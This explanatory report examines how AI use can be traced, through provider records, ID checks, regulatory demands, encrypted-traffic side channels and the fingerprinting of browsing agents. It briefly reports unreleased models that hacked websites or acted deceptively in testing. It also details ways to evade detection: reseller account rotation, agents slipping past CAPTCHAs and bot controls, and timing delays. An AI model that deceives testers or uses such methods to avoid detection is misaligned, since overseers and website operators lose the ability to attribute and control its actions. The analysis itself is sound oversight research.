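Anthropic's ban on commercial access from China also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A passport shows nationality and an IP address suggests location, but neither shows who owns the user's employer. Barred labs can still buy access from resellers, which the US agencies call "transfer stations". Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced accounts when Anthropic banned them, and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

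In such a network, an account no longer corresponds to a single user. Many customers' requests can pass through one account, so a profile of its "user" mixes unrelated customers. One customer's requests can also be spread across hundreds of accounts, so that no account shows the whole job. Banning an account may cut off some harmless customers while barely inconveniencing the lab. The agencies add that some third-party services automatically obscure the metadata that Anthropic found useful for attribution.

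ID checks would make this more expensive. If every account needed a different person's ID, a network of 20,000 accounts would need 20,000 willing people or stolen identities. But a large company might be able to afford that. If a reseller could buy verified identities for $20 each, the 25,000 accounts in the Alibaba case would have cost $500,000, or less than two cents for each of the 28.8 million exchanges. If the provider had closed each account after 50 exchanges, the cost would have risen to 40 cents per exchange. An ID check is therefore a much better deterrent when the provider also detects misuse quickly.

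Companies can also share accounts without a reseller. The agencies say that Chinese developers bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams, and SecureWorld adds that StepFun spread sessions over a pool of employee accounts. An employee in such a scheme could pass an ID check honestly, and the provider would have a real name for an account that many colleagues use. The agencies recommend comparing each account's usage with its subscription type and watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. These are sensible signs to check, although a small startup with a deadline might show them too.

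They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. SecureWorld explains that providers would not tell the account holder, because a distiller who was warned could switch to another route. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) objects that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. The objection is serious, because providers would be acting on a lead rather than proof, and customers cannot appeal against a measure they don't know about.

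### When an agent acts for someone else

Agents make it harder to tell who is behind a request, even when nobody is cheating. Suppose an assistant at a law firm passes an ID check, connects Claude to the firm's email and asks it to sort the messages every morning. The provider knows the assistant's name, but the work may be for a partner at the firm, on behalf of a client, and it may run while the assistant is asleep. The email service receives commands from software that has the assistant's permission, and may be unable to tell which ones the assistant would recognise.

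Anthropic's July privacy policy describes which data Claude shares with a connected service and what Anthropic receives back when Claude completes a task. These records can help reconstruct what an agent did, but they do not establish whose interests it served. To find that out, the provider would need a record of each delegated task, stating who gave the instruction, which person or organisation they acted for and the limits of the task. It would also have to check that record, since a dishonest user could invent a client.

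### The privacy case against ID checks

People who object to ID checks worry about what happens to the data. Persona holds the IDs and selfies of Claude users, and Anthropic's staff can view them through Persona's system, such as when reviewing an appeal. Anthropic says it does not copy the images or train models on them, and that Persona must delete them within set limits. But Persona may use the data to improve its fraud prevention. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* notes that the policy also covers facial geometry templates, which are numerical descriptions of a face. People can't change their face after a leak the way they can change a password. A developer on OpenAI's forum, in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, feared that such data would go to auction when a verification company went bankrupt, or leak when hackers broke in.

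Identity checks also exclude some people. OpenAI accepts physical IDs only from supported countries, and both companies reject digital licences and temporary paper ones. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a long-time customer complains that OpenAI refused access without giving a reason, even though the outside checker had accepted their licence. One complaint does not show how often this happens, but OpenAI's rules allow for it. The company says nobody can manually override a result and that it will not give further details about a decision. Anthropic offers a form for people who cannot complete its check. But reviewing a failed check properly may require the images the user submitted, so a fairer appeal can mean keeping sensitive data for longer.

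The loss of anonymity is harder to fix with better security. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts, violent partners and crimes they have witnessed. A provider that holds the conversations and a verified name can connect them, and a court may be able to order it to. Anthropic says it shares verification data when a valid legal process requires it. If they had to verify their names, some people would probably stop asking, including some with good reasons to ask.

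Supporters of ID checks can reply that providers need them only for risky capabilities. Both companies already work partly this way, and OpenAI lets people who fail a check keep the access they have. Providers can also collect less data. Yoti checks whether a user is an adult and gives Anthropic only a pass or fail. But a pass doesn't show whether the same person has already verified twenty other accounts. To enforce a limit of one account per person, someone has to keep enough information to recognise a returning face or document.

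Limiting checks to risky capabilities works well for a tool that helps people find security flaws, because relatively few users need it and many can explain why. It works much less well against distillation, because the labs wanted coding, data analysis and general reasoning, which are what ordinary customers pay for. A provider that relied on ID checks to keep the labs out would have to check a large share of its honest users too, and would still have to work out which verified accounts were working together.

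## Who outside the company gets to see usage records?

Outsiders mostly see what providers choose to publish. Some other businesses keep their own records of AI use. Courts and regulators can demand more, though little of what they obtain becomes public.

### What companies choose to publish

A company that publishes usage figures decides which customers to include and how to group them. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, for example, compares "frontier" firms with typical ones. At frontier firms, 21% of weekly active users use plugins, which help agents work with company data and tools, compared with 9% at typical firms. These figures can help a manager decide how to introduce agents, and are probably useful to OpenAI's sales staff. But they don't show how many of the firms are hospitals, banks or arms manufacturers, and outsiders cannot regroup the records to find out.

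In their large usage studies, Anthropic and OpenAI used their own models to label private conversations. Outside researchers can question the definitions, but they cannot repeat the analysis by drawing a new sample or relabeling the same conversations. Publishing the conversations would make that possible but would violate users' privacy. A company could instead let researchers run approved queries on its systems and receive only the totals, although they would still have to trust that the records were complete.

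*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 AI companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and how people use their main models after release and the effects of that use. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

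Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators, including some on usage data, and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But some companies had also stopped disclosing some information. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one, and they do not expect market forces to improve many of the weakest areas. The index measures how much companies disclose, so a high score does not mean that anyone has checked a company's usage figures.

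### What an intermediary's records add

OpenRouter is a gateway that gives its customers access to more than 300 models from over 60 providers, so it can compare use across companies, which no single provider can do. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, mostly in the 13 months to November 2025. The researchers work for OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm.

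The researchers who studied OpenRouter's usage records had no access to the text of prompts or answers. They worked from metadata, such as the time of each request, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the model called a tool. To learn what requests were about, they relied on a separate system that OpenRouter runs on about 0.25% of prompts. It applies a Google text classifier to at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt and returns subject labels. The researchers grouped these labels into categories such as programming, roleplay and translation.

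Open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens by late 2025. The weekly share for Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13%, ranging from 1.2% in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Roleplay made up roughly half of open-weight use. Across all models, programming grew from around 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year. The 11% figure is doubtful because consistent labels only go back to May.

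An activity's share of tokens can differ from its share of requests or users. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones. If programming accounts for half of all tokens and uses four times as many tokens per request as other activities, it makes up only 20% of requests. Agents also raise the number of requests per person. The study is therefore compatible with OpenAI's finding that programming made up only a small share of ChatGPT conversations.

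The subject labels have other weaknesses. OpenRouter classifies prompts only from customers who agree to it in exchange for a discount, and people doing confidential or illegal work have reason to refuse. The average prompt had grown to over 6,000 tokens, or perhaps 24,000 characters of English, so the classifier often reads only the opening. The categories can also hide a user's purpose. The researchers counted anything Google's classifier labelled "Adult" as roleplay, and none of the categories they list covers misuse.

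They inferred location from each account's billing details, which they considered more reliable than the location data attached to requests. They acknowledged that some customers pay through third parties and that a multinational company may put all its offices on one bill. Billing location is good enough for comparing continents, but it fails for people who hide where they are. If a reseller in Beijing paid through an account registered in Singapore, its customers in China would be recorded as being in Singapore.

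Small open-weight models lost share on OpenRouter, but Aubakirova and colleagues point out that people most often host these models themselves, which OpenRouter doesn't record, so the models' total use may have grown.

### Microsoft's count of AI users

Microsoft can estimate AI use from a different position, because Windows computers send it diagnostic data unless their users opt out. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, used these data to estimate what share of each country's population aged 15 to 64 uses AI. The calculation has four main steps:

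1. Take the Windows users with at least 90 minutes of recorded use in a month, and find the share who visited any of 19 listed AI services, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek.
2. Multiply this by an estimate of the share of working-age people who have a PC or tablet. The result, D, is the share of the population using AI on those devices.
3. Multiply D by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic to get M, the share using AI on phones.
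4. Add the two and subtract the people counted twice:

AI User Share = D + M − (D × M)

Suppose 30% of Windows users visit an AI service, 60% of people have a computer, and mobile and desktop traffic are equal. D and M are then both 18%, and the formula gives about 33%. The last term assumes that someone who uses AI on a computer is no more likely than anyone else to use it on a phone. Misra and colleagues admit that this is probably wrong and could cause a slight overestimate. The error could be larger. If half the people who use AI on a phone in this example also used it on a computer, the true share would be 27%, and if all of them did, it would be 18%.

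The researchers also adjust the results for countries where few people share diagnostic data, including parts of Europe. If a country's sharing rate is half the global average, its adjusted figure is midway between its own measured AI use and the world average. For example, a country with measured use of 40% would get 30% if the world average were 20%. This prevents extreme results from small samples, but it also makes unusual countries look closer to average than they are.

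The 2025 paper put the global share at 15%, with the United Arab Emirates and Singapore at about 59% and the United States at 26%. The global figure rose from 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026 to 18.8% in the second, according to the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์'s *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026). A Chinese report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gives 33% for the United States. Microsoft (2026) acknowledges that no single metric is perfect and that it is still refining its measurements, so some of the change since 2025 could come from the method.

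Trends and rankings are more trustworthy than exact levels. Many of the assumptions stay the same from one quarter to the next, and the leading countries also rank highly in other indices. The measure can also detect sudden changes. China's estimated share rose from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek released its popular model in January 2025. But Misra and colleagues warn that their data are limited in Russia and Iran, and partly in China, which are among the countries other governments would most like better information about.

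Microsoft's measure doesn't capture purpose, so a visit to Claude counts the same whether someone wants a recipe or malware. It also misses software that reaches a model through an API, and models running on the user's own computer, because neither involves visiting a listed service.

### What regulators and courts can demand

On 14 October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News) reports that an agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and that the investigation had begun that summer. Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). On 26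 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies received similar demands, but the agency did not name them.

These demands are mostly about the companies' own conduct. Documents about an incident might identify the accounts involved, but the reported requests do not include general records of who uses the models and for what. The FTC collects such evidence for possible litigation, so the public may not see any of it unless a case goes to court.

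Courts can also order a company to give users' conversations to the opposing side in a private lawsuit. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations under that order ended in September. In November the judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

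A random sample of that size would be excellent for research, because even a use that appeared in only 1 in 100,000 conversations would turn up about 200 times. But the plaintiffs wanted the conversations as evidence about copyright, and the court's confidentiality rules prevent them from publishing a general study of ChatGPT. The sample is also of little help in finding out who the users are, because identifying details are removed to protect them. Police can seek a named account's records with a warrant, but they usually need a suspect first.

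Companies are also legally required to report some information without being asked, mostly user numbers or incidents. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU every six months. Under this rule, OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. The figure does not include what people searched for. In the United States, Curi reports that a White House task force announced in October 2026 that AI companies must immediately notify the government of incidents. This requirement does not cover ordinary use.

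### What governments disclose about their own use

The US government publishes lists of its own AI projects. An executive order of December 2020 told federal agencies to compile an inventory every year, and Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2022. A typical entry describes a project and its purpose, such as a chatbot that answers questions about benefits. An agency knows why it bought a system, so it can supply this information, which provider records often lack.

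The inventories leave out some of the most consequential uses. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish inventories, and other agencies exclude their national security systems from theirs. An outsider therefore cannot use the inventories to find out whether the military is using a particular model to choose targets, or whether an intelligence agency is using one to search intercepted messages.

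Auditors have found problems even in the civilian lists. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but only five of the 20 had provided complete information about each use. In July 2025 the office found that generative AI projects at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, though some of the increase could reflect better record-keeping. In a count of projects, a trial with five users also counts the same as a system that thousands of officials use every day, and employees who use a chatbot without telling anyone are left out. Searching public documents for AI-written text can reveal some of this unreported use.

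### What happens inside AI companies

AI companies' internal use of unreleased models can affect people outside those companies. Curi describes several incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in testing.

Most of what outsiders know about everyday internal use comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use of Codex, its coding agent, among active users in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, and 13 times higher in its legal department. These multiples do not show how much either department was using. Fortune (2026), covering a September OpenAI post, adds that a few employees were comfortable running many agents, while most used them more sparingly. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed a person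 to step in at least once.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, gives newer figures on how much its researchers use agents and what they get from them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and some used as much as $23,000.

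Outsiders have tried to infer more from these figures. The programmer Willison (2026) noticed that a chart in the September post rose from about $160 per researcher per day in July to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess was that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Emberson fitted a trend to the spending data. The November median is about four times the late-August level, which is consistent with that pace. But both numbers come from OpenAI, so the match does not independently confirm either.

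Dollar values can also mislead. If researchers switched to a model that cost twice as much per token, the figure would double even if they used the same number of tokens. If Willison is right about the new model, part of the August jump could be due to a higher price.

Independent tests of AI models do not show how a company uses its own models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study for the evaluation organisation METR, assessed how well public models can do tasks relevant to AI research. Its results are evidence of what those models can do, but not of what a company's staff are doing with a stronger one. To judge the risks of internal use, an outsider would also need to know which unreleased models were running, which systems they could reach and who was supervising them.

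California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. The companies write these summaries themselves, and the law does not require them to share the underlying usage records.

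## What do network traffic and website visits reveal?

Some observers can detect AI use without a provider's records. Internet companies, employers and states can monitor the connection between a user and a chatbot, and websites can monitor their own visitors, some of which are now AI agents. These observers normally cannot read the conversation, so they rely on traces such as message sizes or mouse movements.

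### What encryption leaves visible

Chatbots encrypt their connections with TLS, the same standard that protects online banking, so someone watching the network cannot read the prompt or the answer. They can usually still see which service the user connects to and when, how much data goes in each direction, and the size and timing of each packet (a small unit of data sent over a network).

The destination of network traffic alone can show that someone is using ChatGPT and not Claude. It is less informative when a business builds AI into its own product. A bank's customers, for example, connect to the bank, whose servers then send requests to the AI provider, so the customers' internet company sees only a visit to the bank. A VPN hides the destination from the local network but reveals it to the VPN company. An employer can read encrypted conversations on the computers it manages by installing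 its own security certificate. People who run a model on their own machine send no traffic to an AI provider when they use it.

Packet sizes are informative because encryption preserves length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, express this as:

size of encrypted data = size of original data + C

C is a small constant. Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it, so that users don't have to wait. This reveals the length of each piece, not just the total length of the answer. If each word travels in its own packet, "Money laundering is illegal" appears on the network as words of 5, 10, 2 and 7 letters. Many other sentences fit that pattern, but far fewer texts fit the pattern of a whole page. In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky used such sequences to reconstruct parts of chatbots' answers.

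The gaps between packets also depend on the text. In a technique called speculative decoding, a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. When the text is predictable, longer runs of drafted tokens pass the check, which changes the size and timing of the packets. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, cites an attack that used these patterns to recognise particular queries with over 90% accuracy. A leak through size or timing is called a side channel.

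### The Whisper Leak study

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether an observer could pick out conversations about one topic, the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of the question and sent each one 100 times to 28 models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the resulting packets, then tested them on 20 versions of the money-laundering question left out of training.

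For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier's precision, averaged over every level of recall (the share of target conversations it finds), was above 97%. But nearly half the conversations in the study were about money laundering, and a real network would carry very few of these. So McDonald and Bar Or projected the results to a setting with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every target conversation.

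| Model and host | Precision at 5% recall | At 10% recall | At 20% recall | At 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o1-mini, OpenAI | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | 100% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 100% | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o, Microsoft | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
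| Nova Pro, Amazon | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

*Selected results from before providers added defences.*

In the projection, precision was 100% at 20% recall for 17 models, and remained 100% at 50% recall for eight of them. For those 17 models, an observer willing to miss four out of five target conversations could apparently trust that every flagged conversation was a target.

The 100% precision figure is much less certain than it looks. The study had at most 11,716 ordinary questions to test on. Even if a classifier made no mistakes on them, its true false positive rate could be as high as about 1 in 3,900, by the 3/n rule for events not seen in a sample. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary conversations would produce about 2.6 false alarms, while one target conversation would produce an average of 0.2 correct flags at 20% recall, so precision would be about 7%. Each test probably used even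 fewer questions. When recall rose to 50%, four models fell from 100% precision to exactly 10.5%, which is the drop that one false alarm among roughly 2,300 questions would cause. Microsoft acknowledges that the volume and variety of the test data limit these projections.

The ordinary questions were also easy to tell apart from the target. An answer about tax law would probably resemble one about money laundering much more than an answer about rainbows would. An observer looking for a sensitive topic in real traffic would encounter many questions on similar topics.

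A determined observer could do better than the study did. When McDonald and Bar Or collected a larger set of 121,111 conversations with one model, their classifiers improved steadily as they added training data. An observer can also watch the same person for months. Even if a classifier caught only 5% of conversations on a topic, someone who had 20 such conversations would have a 64% chance of being flagged at least once, if detections were independent. False alarms would also accumulate, so repeated flags would be better evidence than a single one.

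### What the defences cost

McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025 and published their results that November. By then, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had added defences. Others declined, and several never replied. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already sending tokens in groups, probably to reduce the number of messages rather than to protect privacy.

The researchers tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose partly because the defences worked unusually badly on it:

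| Defence | Classifier score before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add text of random length to each message | 97.5% to 92.9% | Some extra data |
| Send tokens in groups of five | 98.2% to 94.8% | The answer appears in bursts |
| Insert fake packets at random intervals | 98.1% to 93.3% | Typically two to three times as much traffic |

OpenAI and Microsoft chose the first option, and Mistral adopted something similar. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its Azure cloud service no longer practical, even though the classifier still scores 92.9%. That score comes from a test with many target conversations, and a small fall in it can make flags almost useless when the target is rare. In the main experiment, Azure's version of GPT-4o mini scored 93.4% without the defence, but only 2.3% of flags were projected to be correct when the classifier caught 10% of target conversations. A better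 classifier might recover some of the lost performance, and users of providers that made no changes gained no protection.

### What later research adds

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) confirms that streamed answers leak information, using 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open-weight models. The paper's classifier identified the model about 96% of the time, and 92% of the time when the number of possible models was raised to 20. It could also distinguish two models built on the same base, because further training had changed how one wrote.

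The classifier was worse at identifying what people were asking for. It sorted requests into six broad categories, such as summarising, writing code and solving maths problems. Using only the packets that carried the answer, it chose the right category 67% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. The paper's abstract gives 76.7%. The classifier often confused code with maths, since both tend to produce structured, step-by-step answers.

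One category, adversarial requests, made up a sixth of the test. The classifier caught 71% of these, and 66% of its flags were correct, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 7% of all other requests. If only 1 request in 1,000 were adversarial, about 1% of its flags would be correct.

Pouryousef and colleagues also studied teams of agents. Their classifier used the traffic of just one agent to identify which of ten kinds of task its team was doing, and was right 67% to 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the researchers trained the classifier on teams organised one way and tested it on teams organised another way.

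These results provide little evidence about whether the 2025 defences work, because Pouryousef and colleagues ran fairly small models on their own server, without any provider's padding. Their classifier also always chose from a list that contained the right answer. It is well established that streaming leaks information, but none of these studies shows that an internet company can reliably spot a rare topic in the real traffic of a provider that uses such defences.

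### Trackers on chatbot websites

Some advertising and analytics companies learn about AI conversations through trackers, small programs that many websites include to record what visitors do. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) found that 21 AI chat platforms sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent users' exact prompts. Many platforms also sent users' email addresses.

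A title such as "Managing bipolar disorder at work" next to an email address reveals more than any of the traffic experiments did. Encryption does not help, because the platform's own web page sends the information to the tracker as its intended recipient. This is the clearest case of an outside company being able to link a topic to a likely person, although an email address may be shared or false.

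### How agents can identify themselves

An agent that shops or books travel leaves traces on the websites it visits, as well as on the network. Website owners may want to recognise these visits so they can charge for access, stop bots from buying up tickets, or avoid counting software as human readers in their advertising figures.

The simplest way to detect AI agents is to have them identify themselves. Every request to a website includes a line of text called the user agent, which names the browser or bot making the request. Some AI companies also publish the internet addresses their bots use. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that bots should avoid. But anyone can put a false name in the user-agent line, and bots can ignore robots.txt.

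Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard, makes an agent's declared identity much harder to fake. The agent's operator keeps a secret key and uses it to sign part of each request. The website checks the signature against a matching public key. A valid signature is strong evidence that a request came from a particular company's agent, but it does not show which customer gave the instruction.

Signing is voluntary too. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, found that ChatGPT Agent sends signed identity headers. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, list four other agents that do not sign their requests: OpenAI's own Atlas browser, Perplexity's Comet, and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern. A website can therefore learn almost nothing from a missing signature, because the visitor could be a person, an agent whose maker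 has not adopted the standard, or an agent whose operator wants to stay hidden.

### Recognising agents by how they behave

Wang and colleagues tested whether a website could recognise agents that don't identify themselves. They built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and replying in a forum. Seven agents (ChatGPT Agent, Atlas, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern) each completed 1,000 trials, and 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers.

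The researchers compared browser features, such as the screen size, fonts and time zone that a browser reports, with behavioural features, which describe how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. Browser features alone gave an F1 score of 0.82, where F1 combines precision and recall and 1 is perfect. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude were hard to tell apart this way because they could run in ordinary browsers on the same Mac and report identical details. Behavioural features alone scored 0.999, and both together scored 1.

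Mouse movement was one of the clearest signs that a visitor was an AI agent. People move the pointer across the page in a curve, whereas the agents' pointers jumped straight to the place they clicked. People also left much longer and more varied gaps between keystrokes than the agents did. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text instead of typing it, and ChatGPT Agent used the Windows shortcut for pasting even when its browser identified its system as a Mac. Claude normally filled in a whole field at once. When the researchers told it to type, it left less than a millisecond between keystrokes.

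Most of this behaviour comes from how developers built the agents. They could fairly easily add curved mouse movements and realistic pauses. The results also depended on the task. When Wang and colleagues left flight booking out of the training data and then tested on it, the F1 score using behaviour alone fell to 0.63, but it stayed at 0.97 when browser features were added.

The near-perfect scores are also weak evidence of how many real people a website would wrongly flag. The test portion contained only about 110 human sessions, so even with no errors in the test, the true false positive rate could be almost 3%. If 1% of a shop's visitors were agents, that rate would produce 27 false alarms for every 10 agents found. The students were also an unusually uniform group. People who use screen readers, dictation software or password managers may paste text and jump between fields much as agents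 do.

Wang and colleagues then switched on the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that provides security for many websites. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself, and the other six agents finished their tasks. FP-Agent recognised all seven. The comparison favours FP-Agent because the researchers had trained it on these agents and this website, whereas Cloudflare's free controls mainly target known crawlers, which collect pages in bulk. The researchers did not test Cloudflare's paid service. Still, a website with only the free controls may let most browsing agents through undetected.

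Fayolle and colleagues tested a wider range of defences and reached a similar conclusion. Claude for Chrome and the open-source agent OpenClaw, both running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model, got past every defence in the study, including two CAPTCHA systems, which are meant to distinguish people from software. Some agents have "stealth" modes meant to make them look human, but these modes often made the agents easier to detect because they changed some browser details without changing others to match.

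### Naming the agent or the model

Website operators may also want to know which agent is visiting, or which model controls it. Fayolle and colleagues tested how well different technical clues identify visitors, using 1,370 visits from people, six agents and older browser automation tools. The internet address and network owner identified the visitor correctly 60% of the time, and the settings a browser offers when it starts an encrypted connection did so 45% of the time. Combining these clues raised accuracy to 81%. Browser features reached 93%, and all the clues combined reached 99%.

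Agents that run in a company's cloud were easier to identify than those on a user's own computer, which share that person's browser and home internet address. ChatGPT Agent, for example, always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, an odd combination that Wang and colleagues also found. But some cloud agents also use home addresses. Browser Use and Skyvern sent their visits through dozens of US networks, which made the visits appear to come from ordinary households.

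Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, tried to identify six agents from 30 runs each, alongside 30 people and three traditional crawlers. Network features barely distinguished Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and the classifier based on encrypted connection settings identified no Gemini runs correctly. A classifier using behavioural features identified every agent and person.

That perfect score probably overstates what a normal website could achieve. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last of the five test scenarios in all 30 runs, and the classifier's features included which pages a visitor had opened, so it could have learned a pattern specific to this test. The human participants all used the researchers' laptop, so the network features that seemed to identify people may partly have identified that laptop.

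In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a website that already knows a visitor is an AI agent can identify the model behind it. They gave 14 models tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon, using the same software to show each model the pages and carry out its clicks. The highest F1 score for identifying a model was 96%, on one set of tasks. The lowest was 45%, well above the 7% expected from guessing. The most useful clue was timing, such as how long a model paused before acting.

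| | *Whose Agent Are You?* | *Known By Their Actions* |
|---|---|---|
| What the classifier names | The agent, such as Skyvern or Claude | The model controlling the agent |
| Candidates | Six agents, plus people and three crawlers | 14 models |
| Best result | 100% accuracy with behavioural features | 96% F1 for one model on one set of tasks |
| Main weakness | One small test site, and no test on newer versions | Near chance when the agent software changes |

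The fingerprint depends on the combination of model and agent software. Kang and colleagues ran three of their agents on the same GPT-5.4-mini model and could still tell them apart, so the software must leave its own traces. Lugoloobi and colleagues kept the software the same and could tell the models apart, but when they trained a classifier on one kind of agent software and tested it on another, it did little better than guessing. A website would therefore need new training examples whenever the model or the software changed enough, and agents are updated frequently.

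Recognising an unfamiliar model was harder still. Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model out of training at a time and tested whether the classifier marked it as unknown. Results were mostly better than chance, but often not by much. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was included in training. When it was left out, the classifier did worse than chance at marking it as unknown on three of the four sets of tasks, because it mistook Seed-2.0-Lite for a model it had been trained on. The same kind of error would help someone using a private or modified model avoid recognition.

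Adding random delays between actions also made the classifier less accurate, but retraining it on delayed examples restored most of its accuracy. The retrained classifier relied more on where the agent clicked and which keys it used. Delays alone may therefore not hide which model runs an agent, at least from a website that keeps collecting new data.

### Who is using the AI, and why

Each observer has different information about the user:

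| Observer | Was AI used? | Which product or model? | What was it about? | Who was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet company or state | Usually clear when someone connects directly to an AI service | The service; in laboratory tests, often the model | At best a guess from packet patterns | The subscriber, not necessarily the person typing |
| Tracker on a chat platform | Clear | The platform | A title or exact prompt on some platforms | Often an email address |
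| Website that an agent visits | Clear if the agent signs its requests; otherwise a guess | Often the agent, if the website has seen it before | What the agent does on that website | An account if the agent logs in; otherwise perhaps only an internet address |

An internet provider knows who pays for a connection, but a family, a café or an office may share it. When an agent logs in to a website, the website sees an account name, which is no more reliable than the one an AI provider sees. If the agent runs in the cloud, its internet address may belong to the AI company or to an unrelated household.

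A state could narrow this down by combining records. If it obtained both an internet company's logs and a shop's logs, it might notice that someone contacted an AI service seconds before an agent placed an order. On a popular service, thousands of other people would be connected at the same moment, so the match would be only a lead unless it happened repeatedly.

Purpose is harder still to determine, since even a provider that reads the whole conversation can misjudge it. The packets of an answer about money laundering would look much the same whether a compliance officer or a criminal had asked. On a website, an agent buying one concert ticket for a fan makes the same clicks as an agent buying one for a ticket tout. The shop might suspect a tout after 200 purchases, but only if it could tell that the same person had sent all the agents.

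## What does counting computing power reveal?

Every use of a large AI model takes computing power. The most capable models run on specialised chips that are expensive, scarce and mostly kept in large data centres. An observer could therefore track who owns or rents these chips instead of reading anyone's messages. This is a promising way to find the few organisations that train the largest models, but it works poorly for finding the many people who use those models afterwards.

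A company that rents out chips can count much more than a company that sells them. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan's 2023 submission to the US Commerce Department, points out that a seller knows the first buyer but cannot monitor later owners or what they do with the chips. A cloud company deals with its customer throughout the rental, measures usage to bill for it, and can cut off access at any time.

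### Customer checks for computing power

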